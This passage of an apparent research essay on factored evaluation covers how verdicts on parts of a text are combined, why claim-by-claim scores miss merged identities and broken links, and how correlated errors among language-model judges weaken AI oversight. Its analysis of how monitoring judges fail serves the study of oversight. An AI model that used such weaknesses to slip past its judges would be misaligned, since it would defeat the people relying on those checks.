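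$$Q=w_1q_1+w_2q_2+w_{12}\,q_1q_2,$$

and correcting part 1 adds $w_1$ if part 2 is bad but $w_1+w_{12}$ if part 2 is good. Suppose a checker splits a phone number into an area code and a local number. Neither is any use without the other, so $w_1=w_2=0$ and $w_{12}=1$. Averaging would give half marks to a number that connects the caller to a stranger. This is easy to fix for anyone who knows about the interaction, because multiplying the two verdicts gives the right answer.

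Some interactions don't appear in the verdicts at all. Let $r_{12}$ be 1 if two parts really stand in the relation that the text implies, such as being about the same person, and 0 otherwise:

$$Q=w_1q_1+w_2q_2+w_r\,r_{12}.$$

Two texts can have identical verdicts on every part and still differ in quality. Any rule that combines only those verdicts will give both texts the same score.

### Two people with the same name

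In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) describe an AI-written biography that combines two people. Llama-2-13b-chat wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia has two Dick Hanleys, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football figure who died in 1970. Every claim in the biography has support, so its FActScore is 100%, but the man it describes never existed.

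To see how often this happens, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names from Wikipedia, each shared by 4.6 people on average. They gave language models five passages retrieved for each name and had them write a biography from those passages. They scored the biographies with a modified FActScore, which groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, finds the Wikipedia page that best matches the group, and checks every claim in the group against that page alone.

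Three human annotators applied both methods to 100 biographies from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | Score with claims grouped by person | People a reader would count, per text | Actual people, per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Grouping the claims reversed the ranking of Llama and Tulu. Llama tended to copy sentences from the retrieved passages, which made each sentence accurate but often merged several people into one. Tulu copied less faithfully but was better at keeping people apart. Because Chiang and Lee chose names shared by several people, we can't infer much about ordinary biographies from the size of the gap, but the reversal shows that claim-by-claim scores can rank the wrong model higher.

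The repair requires reading the whole paragraph to decide how many people it seems to describe, then matching each person to a page. After that, a judge can check each claim separately, using only the claim and the matching page. When GPT-3.5 did the grouping, its average count of people was within 0.1 of the annotators' for each model.

This lets the parts be judged separately again, but it makes the verdicts somewhat less statistically independent. If the system matches the group to the wrong Dick Hanley, many verdicts will be wrong together. The modified score is also still an average. One biography of a John Hemming combined the lives of three men with that name and still scored 71%, although a reader would think one man had lived all three lives.

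A checker can also write the missing information into each claim. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) add details such as a person's occupation, location or period when a name is ambiguous, and try to add as little as possible. In their test on biographies of people with shared names, a verdict counts as correct only if it matches the human label and rests on the right person's page. Otherwise a judge could get credit for a right answer based on someone else's page.

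A good reason to add little context to each claim is that the added context may itself be wrong. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) uses the false sentence that Quentin Tarantino "was one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema". It splits into three bare claims: he was a director, he was highly influential, and he worked in 1930s cinema. Only the last is false. But if the splitter adds the decade to every claim to make the context clear, all three become false. One wrong date then counts as three errors, because the claims are no longer independent.

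Wanner and colleagues used biographies released by Min and colleagues to measure how much these choices matter. The average score was 33% when the judge saw bare claims and 46% when a model had first added context to the same claims. Adding context to another set of claims changed about 19% of the verdicts, mostly from false to true. Nearly half of the changes to "true" involved claims where a name had replaced a pronoun.

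These figures show that verdicts depend heavily on context, but Wanner and colleagues did not compare the new verdicts with human labels, so a higher score may not be more accurate. The judge was also a small model, and a stronger one might have worked out who "she" was from the prompt, which already named the subject of the biography.

Added context can also be wrong. The judge rejected "Prince Daniel is a member of the Swedish royal family", perhaps because several princes have had that name. It accepted the claim once a model added that Daniel is a sibling of Prince Carl Philip, although he is Carl Philip's brother-in-law. The wrong detail still identified the right man. In another case, a model gave a Mexican wrestler the real name of a different wrestler, and the judge then rejected the true claim that he had begun a wrestling career.

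Wanner and colleagues' solution is to give the judge the bare claim and the expanded version side by side, with an instruction to judge only the bare claim. The judge can then use the interface to understand the claim without also having to check the interface. With this method, the judge correctly accepted the claim about the wrestler's career.

### What splitting leaves out

Sometimes the splitter removes the dependence between claims. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence saying that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in Japan. If the splitter keeps the two facts but drops the "because", both claims are true and the nonsensical sentence scores 100%. Their own score did not include this kind of error, and they knew of no earlier work that did.

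A more careful splitter would list the causal link as a third claim. A judge could reject that claim without seeing the rest of the text, so the link is separable. It is not statistically independent of the other claims, because "B because A" can be true only if both A and B are true. Adding the claim lowers the average only to 67%, which is still too high because the causal link was the main point of the sentence. Causal claims are also harder to look up. A reader can find Tokyo's population in an encyclopedia, but probably not whether a mountain is responsible for it.

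Political statements often depend on something the speaker never says. Suppose a governor announces that the state has gained 50,000 jobs since she took office. A literal check would cover only whether the state gained those jobs. But many listeners will think she is taking credit, so a good fact-checker would also ask whether her policies had much to do with it and whether neighbouring states gained just as many.

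Chen, Sriram and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims*, collected literal and implied questions about more than 1,000 political claims in a dataset called ClaimDecomp. Trained annotators read each claim with a paragraph by professional fact-checkers explaining their assessment, then wrote yes-or-no questions whose answers affect how true the claim is. The answers helped with rating the full claim, and the questions helped with finding evidence.

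Language models given only the claim could write reasonable questions but struggled to predict the complete set. That is a problem for fact-checkers that split the text before they search. A checker may not think to ask about neighbouring states until after learning that they grew faster. The annotators avoided this difficulty by starting from a finished fact-check. ClaimDecomp therefore shows that people can divide such statements into useful questions once they know the relevant facts, which is a weaker result than showing that they can do so beforehand.

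In all these examples, a judge can evaluate the parts once somebody has written them down properly. The failures come from omitting a link or an implied question. A text can also mislead using only true claims, if the author selects and arranges them to suggest something false.

### Why formal proofs are easy to split

Parts can sometimes be judged separately even when they depend on one another. Almost every line of a mathematical proof relies on earlier ones, yet computers check formal proofs one step at a time, and very reliably. A formal proof is written in a language precise enough for a program to verify each step. Lean, a widely used system for writing such proofs, has a small core program that does this.

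A line of algebra shows how a judge can check a step without understanding the proof around it. One proof about linear maps on a seven-dimensional space uses the fact that

$$\lambda^2+\lambda+1=\left(\lambda+\tfrac12\right)^2+\tfrac34>0.$$

Anyone who remembers school algebra can verify this without knowing what $\lambda$ represents in the proof, as long as they know it is a real number. The step would fail if $\lambda$ could be complex, since the left-hand side is zero for $\lambda=(-1+i\sqrt3)/2$. An earlier part of the proof uses the fact that seven is odd to show that $\lambda$ is real. Whoever checks this line can assume that result and leave its proof to another judge.

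Every step in a formal proof has an interface of this kind, made up of the earlier results it uses and the rule that connects it to them. The checker tests whether the step follows from those results. A mistake in line 3 may leave line 10 unproved, but it doesn't affect whether line 10 would follow if line 3 were true. Separate judges could therefore check the two steps without consulting each other.

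A proof should be scored by its weakest step, not by the share of its steps that are valid. If 999 out of 1,000 steps are valid, the proof may still fail to establish its theorem, so a score of 99.9% would be misleading. This weakest-link rule works well here because the program that checks the steps almost never misjudges one.

Formal proofs are probably the most successful case of factored evaluation, even though they lack additivity and the truth of one line often depends on the truth of another. Dependence between parts is an obstacle to judging them separately only when it is unstated. Nothing in the biography of Dick Hanley indicated that its facts came from two different men, whereas the students who matched evidence to sub-claims for Akhter and colleagues had written the connections down. Informal arguments leave many assumptions unstated, and the parts of a plan may share constraints,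 such as a budget, that appear in none of them.

Stating what a part depends on helps only if that statement is short, because a judge who has to read the whole text to understand one sentence gains little from having the text split.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

A recent release of AI-written mathematics shows how much work such a checker can save. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with proofs in Lean (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). If a result has a complete Lean proof, a mathematician can be confident, without reading the argument, that the formal statement follows from the definitions. The other manuscripts still need traditional review. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*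 (The Next Web, 2026).

A correct Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the formal statement means what its author intended. For example, in Lean's ordinary arithmetic for natural numbers, 3 − 5 equals 0 because there are no negative natural numbers. An author who forgets this may prove something other than the intended theorem. Definitions can also be faulty. If a theorem is about objects defined by five conditions that no object can meet at once, the theorem is true but applies to nothing.

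Lean can't detect such mistakes because the file doesn't contain the intended meaning. Someone who knows the subject has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the original problem, which is usually far less work than checking the whole proof. Dividing the proof into smaller steps works extremely well inside the formal system, but it doesn't make this comparison any easier.

### Whether people can create good interfaces

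Outside formal mathematics, somebody has to work out the interfaces. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks this is the hard part. His essay *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource* starts with a story by the design expert Don Norman about his old fridge. It had two temperature controls, labeled as if each controlled one compartment, but adjusting either one affected both.

Wentworth later applied the point to factored cognition, in a critique that he described as deliberately one-sided. He argues that companies have strong reasons to divide mental work into small, self-contained tasks, but that people who have worked in them know how badly this often goes. In one of his examples, a business owner who knows little about law needs a contract from a lawyer who doesn't know the business. Wentworth expects them to produce a worse contract than one person who knew both the law and the business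 would, even though people have had centuries to improve the arrangement.

An engineer who agreed with him gave a more specific reason. On his projects, the best way to fix a laser problem was sometimes to change an algorithm, and a chip problem might disappear once someone realised that the customer needed something slightly different. Ten people could design a complicated device only because they constantly explained things to each other. He thought the project would have failed if a hundred people had each worked for a tenth of the time.

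Wentworth accepts that assembly lines and competitive markets divide work successfully. But he objects that anyone relying on decomposition to make advanced AI safe would need it to work for almost every subproblem, and a single subproblem that people can't divide might ruin the result.

He also cites an experiment by Ought as evidence. From September to November 2018, Ought had programmers solve mathematical puzzles in relay, and it published the results in 2020. Each programmer had ten minutes to read the shared notes and code, make some progress and leave the puzzle for somebody new. A typical puzzle would have taken a programmer working alone 20 to 90 minutes. One of the simpler puzzles was to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers.

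The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. The longest relay involved 41 people and failed, probably because of a single faulty line of code that nobody found. To find it, a player would have had to understand both the problem and the program within ten minutes. One participant remembered opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the whole ten minutes just to read. They made the most progress when earlier players had left a well-defined task. One such task was writing a fast test for prime numbers, which required no understanding of the rest of the problem.

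The failure rate exaggerates how badly the method worked. The 48 hours average 72 minutes per problem, which is within the range one person would have needed, and 15 of the 40 relays had five people or fewer. The players were also new to this way of working, and Ought concluded only that relay was probably less efficient for inexperienced players. The experiment is only a rough test of separability, because the players could see all the earlier work and lacked only the time to absorb it.

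Several people replied to Wentworth that human organisations are a poor guide to AI systems. One pointed out that employees have different interests and are expensive, whereas copies of a model could share a goal and be cheap enough to spend much of their time on coordination. Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal and still had plenty of coordination problems.

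Another reply was that developers could design a good procedure for dividing work once and give it to every copy of a model, while a company has to train each employee. Wentworth found this more persuasive, but thought its supporters should make it central to their proposals and test it on people first. Before the relay, the person who made the argument had predicted that one of the harder problems would take more than 50 times as long as usual, and still expected AI systems to do better. The relay's poor result therefore did little to settle the disagreement, which is mostly about whether AI systems would face the same limits.

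The critique also applies mainly to solving problems in parts, which is harder than evaluating answers in parts. A relay player had to divide a problem that nobody had solved yet. A judge starts with a finished answer, and its author may already know which parts depend on which and can be asked to write this down. If one part still can't be separated from the rest, the supervisor can give it to someone who has read the whole answer, and can still check the other parts separately.

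## Combining verdicts on parts, and how errors add up

The right way to combine verdicts on the parts depends on whether the supervisor wants to know how much of a text is right, which a factuality score measures, or whether all of an argument holds. A judge's occasional mistakes make a factuality score modestly less accurate, but they can make the verdict on an argument nearly useless.

### Five combination rules

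Suppose a text has $n$ parts and the judge gives part $i$ a probability $p_i$ of being right. (A judge who only answers yes or no uses 1 and 0.) The table applies five rules for combining these probabilities to a text with 20 parts, first with every part at 0.95 and then with one part lowered to 0.05.

| Rule | Formula | Question it answers | All at 0.95 | One at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | $\frac1n\sum p_i$ | How much of the text is right? | 0.95 | 0.91 |
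| Weighted average | $\sum w_ip_i\,/\sum w_i$ | How much of what matters is right? | 0.95 | Depends on the weights |
| Harmonic mean | $n\,/\sum(1/p_i)$ | Is the text mostly right, with no part in serious doubt? | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Product | $\prod p_i$ | How likely is it that every part is right? | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Weakest link | $\min p_i\ge t$ | Did every part pass? | Accept | Reject |

FActScore averages the verdicts on a text's parts, while Elicit multiplied the probabilities that each part is correct. The product falls as a text gets longer, even if no single part looks suspicious. This drop is correct if each part has a 5% chance of being wrong, but not if the judge never scores a part above 0.95, even when the part is almost certainly right.

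Hu and colleagues used the harmonic mean as a compromise in their comparison of split and unsplit fact-checking, because a single mistake by the judge can decide the minimum. They accepted a text if its harmonic mean was above 0.5. This rule is more lenient for longer texts. In a text with 40 parts, one part at 0.05 leaves the harmonic mean at 0.66, so the text passes.

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compared several rules for combining reliability estimates for individual claims into a score for the whole answer. They used answers from five language models and estimated each claim's reliability mainly from whether the model repeated it when given the same prompt again. The plain average did best overall. Taking the minimum instead lowered the score's correlation with the answer's actual accuracy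 by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. But they defined accuracy as the share of correct claims, which is itself an average, so the test favored averaging. They note that the minimum may still be better in high-risk uses, where catching any unsupported claim matters more than estimating overall accuracy.

### The same judge under two rules

Take a text with 20 claims, 18 of them true, and a judge who gets 5% of claims wrong, independently of one another. On average, the judge accepts 95% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones, so the expected score is

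$$\frac{18\times0.95+2\times0.05}{20}=0.86.$$

The actual share of true claims is 0.90, but the score averages 0.86, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.05\times0.95/20}\approx0.05$. The average is too low because the judge can wrongly reject any of 18 true claims but can wrongly accept only two false ones. If most of the claims were false, the same judge's score would be too high on average.

Anyone who knows the judge's error rates can correct for this. Let $\theta$ be the true share of correct claims, $q_1$ the chance that the judge accepts a true claim and $q_0$ the chance that the judge rejects a false one. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the expected score as

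$$p=(q_0+q_1-1)\,\theta+(1-q_0).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}=\frac{0.86+0.95-1}{0.95+0.95-1}=0.90.$$

In practice, people have to estimate the error rates from claims with trusted labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when the judge is barely better than chance. For a judge who is right 55% of the time, the denominator is only 0.1, so an error of 0.02 in the measured score becomes an error of 0.2 in the corrected one. Supervisors of strong AI systems would often have this problem, because their judges are likely to be weak.

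Comparisons between texts are more robust. If the judge's error rates are the same for two texts, the expected gap between their scores is 0.9 times the true gap, so the better text still scores higher on average. A fact-checker can therefore score language models too low and still rank them correctly.

If the same judge applies the weakest-link rule to an argument with 20 sound steps, the judge accepts the argument only if all 20 verdicts are correct, which happens with probability $0.95^{20}\approx0.36$. If one of the 20 steps is bad, the judge accepts the argument only by missing that step and accepting the other 19, which happens with probability $0.05\times0.95^{19}\approx0.02$.

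So the rule stops almost every flawed argument but also rejects nearly two thirds of the sound ones. Suppose half the arguments that reach the judge are sound and the rest have one bad step. An accepted argument is then sound 95% of the time, but about 40% of the rejected arguments are sound too, so a rejection is only weak evidence of a flaw. Longer arguments are more likely to be wrongly rejected, and with 100 steps the judge would accept fewer than 1% of the sound ones. To accept 90% of sound 20-step arguments, a judge could wrongly reject only about one sound step in 190.

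A supervisor could instead make the judge more lenient, so that it wrongly rejects only 0.5% of sound steps but misses 30% of bad ones. It would then accept 90% of sound arguments and 27% of arguments with one bad step. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a bad argument does.

Another option is to have three judges vote on each step. If each errs on 5% of steps independently, the majority errs on only 0.7%. The panel would accept 86% of sound 20-step arguments and fewer than 1% of those with one bad step. This would largely solve the problem, but only if the judges make different mistakes.

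### Twenty verdicts can be worth four

A single judge's mistakes can also be related, as when a fact-checker relies on the wrong Dick Hanley's page. Take a text with $n$ true claims and a judge who wrongly rejects each with probability $\varepsilon$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two errors. The variance of the average verdict is then

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{n}\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big].$$

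The first factor is the variance with independent errors, and the bracket is the penalty for correlation. Dividing $n$ by the bracket gives the number of independent verdicts that would produce an equally precise average, called the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

With 20 verdicts and a correlation of 0.2, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is $20/4.8\approx4.2$, so the 20 verdicts carry about as much information as four independent ones. For a judge who errs on 5% of claims, the standard deviation rises from 0.05 to 0.11. Adding more claims helps very little, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/\rho$, which is 5 here.

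Correlation has a different effect on the weakest-link rule. If a judge's false alarms are concentrated in a few arguments, more of the other sound arguments pass. For example, suppose the judge's 20 verdicts on one argument in five are either all correct or all wrong, and its errors are otherwise independent. It would accept 48% of sound arguments, compared with 36% if all its errors were independent. But correlation can also mean that a judge accepts every step of a flawed argument because the argument is well written.

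### How often language models make the same mistakes

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that different language models share many of their errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on the other, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from tempting wrong options or mistakes in the answer key, which would make independent models agree too.

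Shared errors also distort a single judge's scores. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their mistakes as correct whenever it had made the same ones. The effect was often stronger for models from the same company. So a judge's error rates can depend on which model it is judging, and a correction based on one model's answers may not work for another's.

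*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found the same kind of bias in judges that read free-form answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers correct for a small model from its own family and 67% for a larger Llama model, although the Llama model had scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the smaller model 41%. Across nine judges, models whose mistakes resembled the judge's got higher scores even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. These judges relied on their own knowledge. A fact-checker that reads evidence might show less of this bias, but it can still misread the evidence in the same way as the system it checks.

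*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tests a task closer to that of a fact-checking judge. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided whether one short text supported, contradicted or left open another. The models were given all the information they needed, and the correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. On the main dataset of 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Kohli estimates that a panel of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%.

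Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation to 0.46. Giving more accurate judges more weight barely helped. Across four datasets, the best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

Kohli estimates that panels of people are roughly twice as independent as panels of models. That comparison favors people, because the human majority defined the correct answer, so people as a group could not all be wrong. Many of the items were also ambiguous. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.7 independent votes.

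Newer models' errors are not clearly less correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. In a panel of ten judges built from five small open models, the average error correlation was 0.21, making the panel equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the correlation was 0.56, making the three equivalent to only 1.4. These three models were right 92% of the time on average, but their mistakes often fell on the same items. Adjusting for how hard the items had been for the small models hardly changed the correlation. Errors in the reference labels could still explain part of it, since very accurate judges would all seem to be wrong on a mislabeled item.

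A panel with a larger effective size is not always more accurate. Adding three Gemini models and five small open models to the three frontier judges raised the effective size from 1.4 to 3.8, but the majority's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 91.5%. The added models made different mistakes from the frontier judges, but made mistakes more often.

Using a different type of judge may not make errors independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster alternative for grading against a rubric. The two types made correlated errors, and combining them in sequence brought only small gains. The paper suggests possible causes, such as overly literal reading and conventions the rubric left unstated, but its data could not separate them.

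These results greatly weaken the case for putting three judges on every step. Suppose the three judges share a single verdict on 56% of steps and err independently on the rest, which matches the correlation Hossain and colleagues found for the frontier models. The panel would then accept 53% of sound 20-step arguments, compared with 36% for one judge and 86% for three independent ones. Tripling the number of judges still helps, but much less than the usual assumption of independent errors implies.

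Correlation also affects comparisons between AI systems. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 response pairs and tested whether the judges preferred the better responses. In 28% of the sets from one category, the result was statistically significant only if they wrongly counted the judges' 1,000 votes as independent. A similar mistake is easy to make in fact-checking, where 50 biographies may yield 1,000 claims. A careful comparison should treat each biography, rather than each claim, as one independent observation.

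### A central falsehood among twenty claims

A plain average can mislead even if every verdict is correct. A page of advice about a medicine might make 20 claims. Nineteen are true and cover its history, its manufacturer and how it works, but the other gives a dose ten times too high. The page scores 95%, the same as one that gets only the manufacturer's founding year wrong.

*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) presents a dataset of answers with errors in key information and shows that existing scores hardly detect them. The paper introduces *VITAL*, a set of measures meant to address this, which did moderately better. It also suggests weighting each claim by importance, but notes that it is unclear where the weights should come from.

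Ranking the claims by importance doesn't settle how much weight each should get. If the weights fall evenly from 20 for the most important claim to 1 for the least, the wrong dose, ranked first, accounts for only 20/210 of the total, and the page still scores about 90%. Under the same ranking, the dose could instead carry as much weight as the other 19 claims together, which would bring the score down to 50%.

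*MAD-Fact* (2025) describes a system in which several strong models answer the same question, and a fact gets more weight the more of their answers mention it. This takes little effort, but models that make the same errors probably also omit the same facts. Frequency is also a poor guide to importance when a rarely mentioned warning matters more than the facts every answer repeats. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead weights facts from reference sources by their relevance and salience, and counts both the errors in an answer and the important facts it leaves out.

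Other rubrics weigh errors by their effect on the conclusion. Judges who follow the rubric in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) count only evidence that bears on the central takeaway, so a mistake in an example makes no difference unless correcting it would change that takeaway. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), raters score how central the claims attacked by a critique are to a position. The top score of 1 means that the position would collapse if those claims were false. Raters consider the attacked claims together, which matters when an author gives two separate reasons for a conclusion. Refuting only one may do little damage while refuting both would defeat the conclusion, and giving each reason a fixed weight can't capture that.

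A plain average also weights sentences, according to how many claims the splitter makes from each. A sentence divided into five claims counts five times as much as one left whole. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) found that FActScore was sensitive to how text was split.

It is better to choose weights deliberately than to leave them to accident, but doing so requires knowing what the text is for. A historian of medicine might care more about the founding year than the dose. Someone judging a single claim can't see this, so the weights have to come from the reader or from someone who has seen the whole text. That person can usually weight the claims in a factual text without checking them, but in an argument, deciding which steps the conclusion depends on may be a large part of evaluating it.

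### Judges that may abstain

So far, the judge has had to give a verdict on every part. A judge that may abstain can pass difficult parts to someone else, but the combination rule then has to handle the missing verdicts. Suppose a judge accepts 14 of 20 claims, rejects two and abstains on four. Leaving out the four gives a score of 88%, while counting them as unsupported gives 70%. Reporting a range of 70% to 90%, which covers every possible outcome for the four, is more informative.

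Abstention is especially useful with the weakest-link rule. Suppose the earlier judge, which errs on 5% of steps, now abstains on 10% of steps, including four fifths of those it would have got wrong. It then gives a wrong verdict on only 1% of steps. If a person correctly settles the steps it abstains on, the two together accept 82% of sound 20-step arguments, up from 36%. The person checks only two steps per argument on average.

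This depends on the judge being less confident when it is likely to be wrong. In one of Bouchard and colleagues' tests, dropping the half of the claims with the lowest confidence raised the accuracy of biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash from 72% to about 90%. But for every 100 claims, the filter removed about 27 true ones along with 23 false ones. If a person checked the removed claims instead of dropping them, more than half of that work would go into confirming true statements.

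Kohli describes an earlier framework, *Trust or Escalate*, that uses a single model's confidence to decide when to ask a person. Disagreement within a panel is another possible signal. On Kohli's main dataset, the panel was right 63% of the time when its members disagreed and 91% of the time when they were unanimous. But they disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 items, so a person reviewing every disagreement would have had to check most of the dataset. That person would still have missed about a tenth of the panel's errors, because the panel was unanimous on those items.

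## Judging arguments step by step

The 5% error rate in the calculations for 20-step arguments was an assumption. In January 2020 Ought published an experiment that measured how well people judge the steps of short arguments when each person sees only one step. The judges could tell some bad arguments from good ones, but their success depended heavily on how Ought combined their verdicts, and dividing the arguments more finely did not clearly help. Since then, researchers have run similar tests with language models as judges and mathematical proofs as the arguments.

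### Ought's experiment with film reviews

One of Ought's employees, acting as the expert, read a randomly chosen film review and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% confident that the claim was true or at least 90% confident that it was false, and argued for it either way. The argument was a small tree, with the main claim at the top, subclaims supporting it, and quotes from the review supporting each subclaim. A second expert tried to undermine each step, but could only add other quotes from the review.

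The judges did not see the review. Some saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim and its quotes, and estimated how likely the subclaim was given those quotes. The supporting quotes could total at most 200 characters, and the rebuttal another 200.

At least four people judged each step, and Ought combined their estimates by taking a percentile. For example, if four judges said 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile would be 17.5%. A low percentile gives sceptical judges more influence. A step passed if the result was above a chosen threshold. Under the weakest-link rule, the argument passed only if every step did.

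Ought tested three versions of each argument. At depth 0, judges saw only the main claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim and a few quotes in a single step. At depth 2, the argument also included subclaims and had 4.2 steps on average. The analysis covered 2,722 individual judgments and 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones.

At depth 0 the judges were guessing, with a median estimate of 50% for both true and false claims. For each depth, Ought picked the percentile and threshold that accepted the largest share of true claims (recall) while keeping the share of accepted claims that were true (precision) above 80%. The table shows the results.

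| Version | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0: claim alone | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Depth 1: claim and quotes | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Depth 2: claim, subclaims and quotes | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

At depth 2, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. With so few claims, one more false acceptance would have lowered precision from 0.91 to 0.83. Ought also chose the settings after seeing the data, which makes the results look better than they would on new arguments.

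The best setting used the 1st percentile, so a single very sceptical judge could cause an argument to be rejected. Other settings did much worse. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, precision fell to 0.60 and accuracy to 0.59, while recall was 0.50. With the median and a threshold of 75%, accuracy was 0.55. Rejecting every argument would have given an accuracy of 0.51.

The settings mattered so much because judges disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read. Even in arguments for false claims, the average estimate for most steps was above 50%. Still, the judgments gave some indication of which claims were false. Nine of the arguments for false claims had a step whose 25th-percentile estimate was below 25%, compared with one of the arguments for true claims.

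Ought's experiment shows that evidence helped the judges, but it can't show that dividing the argument helped them. The relevant comparison for factored evaluation is between depth 1 and depth 2, because judges had evidence in both but only depth 2 divided the argument. Depth 2 accepted one more true claim and one fewer false one, and Ought says its results don't show whether the two depths really differ. Depth 2 also had a slight advantage, because some of its judges could read up to 400 characters of subclaims. The experiment has no whole-text baseline, since nobody judged the claims after reading the whole review under the same conditions, apart from the experts who supplied the correct answers.

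The arguments were also unusually well suited to the method, because the expert who built each tree had chosen the claim, with instructions to pick one that a depth-2 tree would support well. Ought expected its results to apply to only a narrow range of claims.

### Why the judges went wrong

Ought examined the errors under the 25th-percentile setting, where nine false claims passed and 12 true ones failed. One false claim was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". The expert supported it with two quotes that called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, and the review mentions that one of them is a college graduate.

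Ought describes the problem with conditional probabilities. Let $S$ be the false claim, $q$ the quote and $t$ the full text of the review. In cases like this,

$$P(S\mid q)>0.6\qquad\text{but}\qquad P(S\mid q,t)<0.1.$$

A judge who sees only the quotes and thinks the claim is probably true has reasoned correctly. The information that would change the verdict may be scattered through a 5,000-character review, and the second expert could not fit it into a 200-character quote. The judge therefore needed much more information for this step than the experiment allowed the experts to pass on.

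Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasized the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. In fact, the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. A very careful judge might have noticed that no subclaim specified which aspect of the film the reviewer wanted people to see. But the judge could not tell that this gap concealed an error, and the second expert had no quote to demonstrate it. Judges overlooked missing evidence of this kind in eight of the nine false claims that passed. Overly complex steps also contributed in eight of the nine.

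Half of the true claims that failed had only indirect evidence. In one review, Ebert describes a decent woman called Ruth who puts up with a racist at the nursing home where she works, a driver blowing smoke in a traffic jam, and a stranger who gives away the plot of her novel. Ebert doesn't say in this passage that the film is good, but the paragraph as a whole gives that impression, which is hard to convey in a few short quotes. The experts' own mistakes, such as ambiguous claims or poorly built trees, contributed to eight of the 12 failures.

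Ought thought it could fix most of these problems. It proposed letting critics explain their objections in words, making the steps simpler, having several people check each claim before anyone argues for it, and using deeper trees to help with indirect evidence. It had not tested any of these changes.

Letting critics explain themselves would probably have helped with the activists. A critic could have said that the activists were adults and quoted the line about the college graduate, which a judge could easily have checked. This would work only if the critic had read the whole review and wanted the judge to get the right answer. Deeper trees seem less promising for Ruth's story, because somebody would still have to break up a paragraph that works only as a whole. It would be simpler to show one judge the entire paragraph.

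### Answering subquestions in separate contexts

Hiding the rest of an argument can also protect a judge from being misled by it. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic tested something similar in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), but their model answered questions instead of judging answers. In factored decomposition, the model split a question into subquestions, answered each in a fresh context, and used the answers to reach a conclusion. The researchers compared this with ordinary step-by-step reasoning on 1,200 multiple-choice questions.

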